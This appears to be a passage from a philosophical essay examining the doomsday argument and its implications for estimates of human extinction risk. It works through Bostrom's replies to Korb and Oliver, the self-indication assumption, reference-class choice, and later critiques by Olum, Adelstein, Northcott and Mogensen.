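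Bostrom agrees with Sober that no physical process distributes birth ranks at random, but they disagree about whether people may assign probabilities as if one did. Sober's requirement of a real chance process looks too strict, because it would also rule out the bet in Leslie's two-batch experiment. Nobody in that experiment is put in a batch at random, yet 5,000 of the 5,003 people would win the bet.

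### Dying before the end of the article

In their remaining objection, Korb and Oliver apply the doomsday argument to a single life. A reader counts the minutes since she first realised that the argument might apply to her own lifespan. She has only just started counting, so they say that by the same reasoning she should expect to die before she finishes their article.

Bostrom's first reply is that Korb and Oliver have forgotten the prior. A healthy reader has a tiny chance of dying in the next half hour, and even a large shift need not make her expect to die. But some rough figures, which are not Bostrom's, suggest that this reply isn't enough. Say that risk is one in ten million, which is about right for someone in early middle age, and that otherwise she has 40 years left, or about 21 million minutes. The 1/N likelihood is 700,000 times higher for a total of 30 minutes than for a total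 of 21 million, which raises her risk to about one in fifteen. She still shouldn't expect to die, but nobody would accept that figure, so Bostrom needs his other two replies.

The reference class here consists of moments of experience instead of whole people. Korb and Oliver count only moments at which someone knows about the doomsday argument. They give no reason for this choice, which Bostrom finds implausible, and it greatly affects the result. If a 40-year-old reader instead counts every minute since her birth, dying at 80 would give her twice as many moments as dying today, not 700,000 times as many.

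Bostrom's third reply is that the calculation leaves out some observers who belong in the reference class. He calls them outsiders and holds that SSA can give wrong answers when there are any. He explains this no-outsider requirement with extraterrestrials. In his example, we know that there are a million small civilisations, with 200 billion people each over their whole history, and a million large ones with 200 trillion each. Ours is one of them, and the evidence about wars, diseases and so on gives a 10% chance that it is small.

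Most people in this universe live in large civilisations. A random person is 1,000 times as likely to be human if humanity is large, because there are then 1,000 times as many humans. This lowers the odds that our civilisation is small from 1 to 9 to 1 to 9,000, a probability of about 0.011%. We then learn that we are among the first 200 billion humans, which is certain if humanity is small and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it is large. This returns the odds to 1 to 9, the original probability of 10%. Someone who ignored the extraterrestrials would make only the second adjustment and reach odds of 1,000 to 9, or about 99%.

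For the reader, the outsiders are the moments in other people's lives. If she lives long, she has more moments, so a random moment is more likely to be hers. This exactly offsets the surprise of finding herself so near the beginning, and her risk goes back to one in ten million. This reply is the most convincing of the three, and it works even if Korb and Oliver are right about the reference class.

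Leslie rejected the no-outsider requirement, and Bostrom suspects this was because he was relaxed about reference classes. According to Bostrom's 1996 paper, Leslie thought that people could largely choose the class to suit their question, so someone asking about humans could count only humans. He even allowed the class of people born this week or later. This week's births would be exceptionally early in that class if humanity lasted another century, but Leslie thought the tiny prior probability of extinction this week would prevent an absurd conclusion. Bostrom objects that the size of the probability shift varies with the class while the prior stays fixed, so the same prior can't compensate for every choice of class.

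Bostrom's argument is stronger, and another of his examples shows why outsiders matter. A thousand people already exist, and a coin toss determines whether one or ten more are added. If you discover that you are one of the additions, ten additions are about ten times as probable as one, because the additions would make up about 1% of everyone instead of 0.1%. This difference would disappear if the original thousand were left out.

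The requirement is a weaker defence against the doomsday argument when the argument is applied to humanity than when it is applied to the reader's own lifespan, because life tables record how long other people live, but nobody knows what proportion of civilisations end early. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom points out that merely suspecting there are extraterrestrials doesn't cancel the shift towards early extinction. If the argument is otherwise sound, our early position is evidence that short-lived civilisations are more common than we had thought, and so that ours is more likely to be one of them.

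## What follows for estimates of extinction risk

In Bostrom's main example, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and a low birth rank raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to about 98%. But this is not a 98% chance of extinction in any particular period.

### From a total to a date

The exact birth rank doesn't affect the result unless it exceeds 200 billion, which would rule out the smaller total. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, uses a newer estimate of 109 billion births so far, well above the usual 60 billion. Either rank is possible under both totals, so the likelihood ratio is still 1,000 and the answer is still 98%.

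The choice of hypotheses matters much more. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* treats the comparison of two totals as a simplification, and notes that a finer division would give more exact numbers without changing the principle. But the numbers can change a lot. Suppose someone keeps 5% on 200 billion but splits the other 95% equally between 2 trillion and 200 trillion. After the update, 200 billion has a probability of 51%, 2 trillion has 48.5% and 200 trillion has 0.5%. The galactic future is still very unlikely, but the probability of the smallest total is about half, down from 98% when 200 trillion was the only alternative.

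Predicting when humanity would reach a given total number of births requires a population forecast. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagines a population that levels off at 12 billion, with people living for 80 years, which means 150 million births a year. If 60 billion people have been born so far, humanity would reach a total of 200 billion in about 930 years. With the newer estimate of 109 billion, it would take about 600 years. If the population shrank to 100 million, the remaining 91 billion births would take about 73,000 years.

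A small total might not mean extinction, because our descendants could change so much that they no longer belong in our reference class. Bostrom therefore thinks the argument supports a list of possibilities, of which early extinction is only one.

### Leslie's own estimate

Leslie ended up far less pessimistic than the 98% example. Bostrom reports that Leslie gave a 5% prior for extinction within 200 years and a 70% chance of colonising the galaxy, but Leslie's published figures differ a little. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at about 5% before considering the doomsday argument and 40% afterwards. His book, published the following month, was slightly more hopeful. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, quotes him as putting the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries at "perhaps as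 high as 70 per cent". Bostrom's 70% may be a loose report of this passage, although surviving for five centuries is a much smaller achievement than colonising the galaxy.

Going from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds of extinction by about 13, and going from 5% to 30% multiplies them by about 8. Leslie's own figures imply a much larger factor. He wrote that about one in ten of all humans so far are alive today, but that people alive today might be only one in 10,000 of all humans ever if humanity had a long future. That ratio of 1,000 would have raised his estimate from 5% to 98%.

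He held back at least partly because of indeterminism, the view that the present state of the world does not fix everything that will happen. The abstract of *Risking human extinction* refers to a "weakened form" of the argument that allows for the world probably being indeterministic. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, adds that the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world. This seems to be because the total number of humans may depend on chance events that haven't happened yet, whereas an urn holds a definite number of balls when someone draws from it.

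Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, suggests a way to make sense of this. An experimenter fills rooms 1 to 10, and then the person in room 10 tosses a coin to decide whether the experimenter will fill another 990. If the coin is truly random, the experimenter has to fill the first ten rooms without knowing whether the others will be needed, so she can't give you an equal chance of being in each room that ends up occupied. She could do so only if the result were predictable.

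Bostrom does not accept that indeterminism weakens the argument, and he seems to be right if SSA is only a rule about belief. Someone who has lost track of their room number doesn't know whether the coin has been tossed, and can consider every room equally likely whether or not the toss was predictable. If Bostrom is right, Leslie had no good reason to stop at 30% or 40%. Even if indeterminism does weaken the argument, it is hard to see why it should reduce a factor of 1,000 to about 10 rather than to 2 or 500.

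### How SIA cancels the shift

The main rival answer is the self-indication assumption (SIA). It cancels the shift because it multiplies the prior for each total N by N, which offsets the 1/N likelihood:

P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N)

In the example, SIA first cuts the 5% risk to about 0.005%, and taking the low birth rank into account then raises it back to 5%. Bostrom credits the philosopher Dennis Dieks with first using this idea against the doomsday argument, in 1992. Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed in 1994 that the two adjustments cancel exactly.

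To explain why existing at all should count as evidence for a larger population, the physicist Olum starts from a coin toss like the one in Bostrom's dungeon, where heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand. For someone in one of the first ten rooms, SSA alone makes heads 99% probable, while adding SIA makes it 50% probable.

Olum compares this with two experiments on people who already exist. In one, the experimenter picks subjects at random from a large pool, ten if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Being picked is 100 times more likely with tails, and a low room number then cancels that evidence. In the other, she decides beforehand to include you however the coin lands, so being picked is no evidence about the coin, and a low room number makes heads 99% probable. Both sides accept these answers but disagree about which experiment is more like being born.

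Olum chooses the random draw because everyone in it can reason in the same way. The guarantee of a place can't hold for everyone, since only ten people take part if the coin lands heads. Bostrom replies in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that nobody could have discovered that they didn't exist, whereas people left in the pool can discover that the experimenter didn't pick them. This difference is real, but it is not clear that it makes existence uninformative. Neither experiment seems able to settle whether existence is informative.

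### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, which they consider equally probable. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, by SIA, the second theory is already a trillion times more probable. Nothing cancels this preference for the second theory, because the philosopher does not know their own birth rank among all the observers in the universe.

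Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories start out equally probable, but says they may not be. If a stranger promises to repay your dollar with ten million tomorrow, you will probably keep the dollar, which suggests that you trust larger promises less. A theory's initial probability might likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes.

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply that cosmologists have no such bias against large universes. They also change the story so that the two theories agree about the size of the universe, but one has a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher bets $10,000 on that theory against the physicists' $1,000, and loses when an experiment favours the other. The experiment had a one in a million chance of giving the wrong result, but the philosopher started with odds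 of a trillion to one, so still favours the theory with more observers by a million to one and bets again.

This foolish-looking result depends on total confidence in SIA. Adelstein (2024) points out in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* that nobody should be that confident in a disputed principle. Suppose the philosopher is 99% sure of SIA and would consider the two theories equally probable if it were false. The less crowded universe then starts with a probability of about 0.5%. After the experiment favours it by a million to one, the odds are about 5,000 to 1 in its favour, and the philosopher should refuse the second bet. It is still strange that the philosopher starts at 0.5% when the physicists say 50%.

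Bostrom also objects that SIA would make people certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers if they gave the idea any chance at all. Adelstein accepts that SIA strongly supports the existence of every possible person, which is at least as extravagant. This is a lot to accept to avoid the doomsday argument, though Adelstein thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Risks with known probabilities

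In a *Synthese* paper, Adelstein argues that anyone who adopts an alternative to SIA has to accept the doomsday argument and some stranger conclusions. In one example, a device will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 is 47. There are few other threats, so humanity will probably have a long future if any other number comes up. Suppose, as before, that 200 billion people will ever live if the number is 47 and 200 trillion if it isn't. The chance of 47 is 2%, but SSA raises it to about 95%.

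Adelstein takes another example, about Adam and Eve, from Bostrom. They know that having a child will lead to billions of descendants, and they firmly decide to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The doomsday argument implies that Adam can be nearly certain the deer will come. Bostrom has defended this conclusion, while denying that Adam's plan would cause the deer to appear. He says that good reasoning will sometimes mislead people in unusual positions. Adelstein replies, persuasively, that Adam's confidence was unjustified even if the deer does come.

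In *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, Northcott makes a similar point by imagining that astronomers discover an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in a few days and killing everyone. Northcott thinks this estimate should "trump" any adjustment based on the doomsday argument. If a second asteroid had the same chance of hitting Mars, it would be absurd to give the two collisions different probabilities merely because only one would end human history.

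Northcott says that the doomsday argument would lower the astronomers' 50% estimate of the probability of a collision with the Earth, because he treats the argument as a separate estimate, on which humanity is unlikely to end this week. The Carter-Leslie version would instead raise the probability, because a collision gives the smallest possible total number of births, N. If 60 billion people have been born and a miss would lead to a total of 200 billion, the 1/N likelihood raises the risk from 50% to 77%. If a miss would lead to 200 trillion, the risk rises to 99.97%. This correction leaves the doomsday argument with at least as serious a problem, because the astronomers still have good grounds for saying 50%.

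Northcott also offers toy figures in which a precise empirical estimate outweighs a vague one from the doomsday argument. They don't fit the Carter-Leslie version either, which multiplies the odds by the same factor no matter how carefully the prior was measured. Good evidence can outweigh a factor of 1,000 only by making the prior odds very lopsided. The asteroid example is better understood as a reason to doubt the 1/N likelihood itself. If that likelihood shouldn't change a 50% risk from an asteroid, it's unclear why it should change a 5% risk from all causes combined. Northcott argues that greater uncertainty about the empirical estimate doesn't justify the change, and he seems to be right.

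SIA gives the same answer as the astronomers, and it leaves the chance of 47 at 2%. It can still give odd results about the past. Suppose a poker game a century ago would have made the universe infinite only if the players were dealt many royal flushes. A supporter of SIA should then be confident that they were. Adelstein finds this acceptable, since people often infer unlikely past events from present evidence. For estimating extinction risk, SIA at least has the advantage that it does not change known chances of future events.

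But SIA does not always leave the overall estimate of extinction risk unchanged. Adelstein discusses a 2010 argument by Katja Grace, which starts from the puzzle of why we see no aliens. Perhaps life rarely reaches our stage, or perhaps many civilisations reach it and then die out. Suppose a thousand civilisations reach our stage in the first case and a million in the second, but only a thousand spread through space in either case. SIA then favours the second case by 1,000 to 1, because it contains 1,000 times as many people in our position. Our low birth rank among humans doesn't cancel this, since the comparison is between civilisations that have all got only as far as ours.

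Adelstein replies that the difference may disappear if the universe is infinite or if large civilisations simulate many people like us. He acknowledges that these replies are speculative, so someone who uses SIA to dismiss the doomsday argument should still ask what it implies about other civilisations.

### Bostrom's verdict

Bostrom defended the doomsday argument against Korb and Oliver without endorsing it. He also rejects SIA, so he relies instead on the choice of reference class to avoid the shift. With Ćirković, he argues that SSA leaves out some of what people know. A person knows which human they are and what time it is, and may use different reference classes at different times.

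The estimate depends on who is counted in the reference class. If the class contains all humans who ever live, it is 1,000 times larger on one hypothesis than on the other, and the 5% prior rises to 98%. If it contains only people alive in the early 21st century, it is the same size on both hypotheses and the prior stays at 5%. Bostrom and Ćirković call the doomsday argument inconclusive because people are free to reject the assumptions that produce the higher figure, and arguably ought to, given the conclusions those assumptions lead to.

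Some reference classes are still unreasonable. Bostrom imagines a haemophiliac who wonders whether gene therapy will eliminate the condition long before humanity dies out. It would be silly for her to become more confident of this because it would make her position among all haemophiliacs more typical. Adelstein objects that leaving out future people, as Bostrom's solution does, seems arbitrary. The solution also doesn't help someone who starts out not knowing when they live, learns that they are the first human, and then has to decide how many more to expect.

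Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, is unconvinced by Bostrom's verdict for a different reason. All reasoning from frequencies requires a choice of reference class, so the doomsday argument is not unusual in needing one. That is true, but an insurer can check which classes predict deaths well, and nobody can do that for human extinction. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further than Bostrom and argues that reason never dictates how to assign probabilities that are purely about where or when one is. If so, the 98% and the 5% are both permissible, and a doomsayer can't say that people who disagree are making a mistake.

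### Influence over the future

Mogensen's own argument replaces birth rank with importance. He starts from the view that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. If we survive it, we may spread to other planets and become very hard to wipe out. People alive now would then be among the most important who ever live, because they can affect whether later generations exist.

Suppose that 10 billion people live during the dangerous period and that nobody else is as important. These 10 billion make up 10% of humanity if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Treating oneself as a random human therefore favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, and a 5% prior for that total again becomes about 98%.

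Mogensen thinks this argument survives even though the original one fails. In his view, knowing "I am here now" already cancels the effect of SIA and makes birth rank redundant, so nothing is left to cancel the further evidence of one's importance. But his own figures suggest that SIA cancels this version too. He assumes that one's present location would be occupied on either hypothesis, which places one among the first 100 billion people. Ten billion of those are important whether or not trillions more follow. The probability of being important is therefore 10% on either hypothesis, and learning that one is important should change nothing.

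The argument still has force for someone who accepts SSA without SIA. Mogensen considers whether such a person could avoid the conclusion by supposing that the danger never passes, so that people today are not unusual. This hardly helps, since a constant risk of 15% per century would make extinction more than 99% likely within 3,000 years. The better way to avoid the conclusion is to doubt that people today have much influence. If the problems are too large and institutions too slow for anyone to change the odds, people today are not especially important even if they live at a dangerous time.

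Mogensen leans towards this second answer, though he isn't sure. It would leave the estimate of extinction risk much closer to its original value, but reduce the expected benefit of trying to lower that risk. Leslie hoped the doomsday argument would encourage people to take more precautions. Mogensen's version could instead make them less confident that precautions will work, and he leaves open whether reducing extinction risk should then remain a priority.
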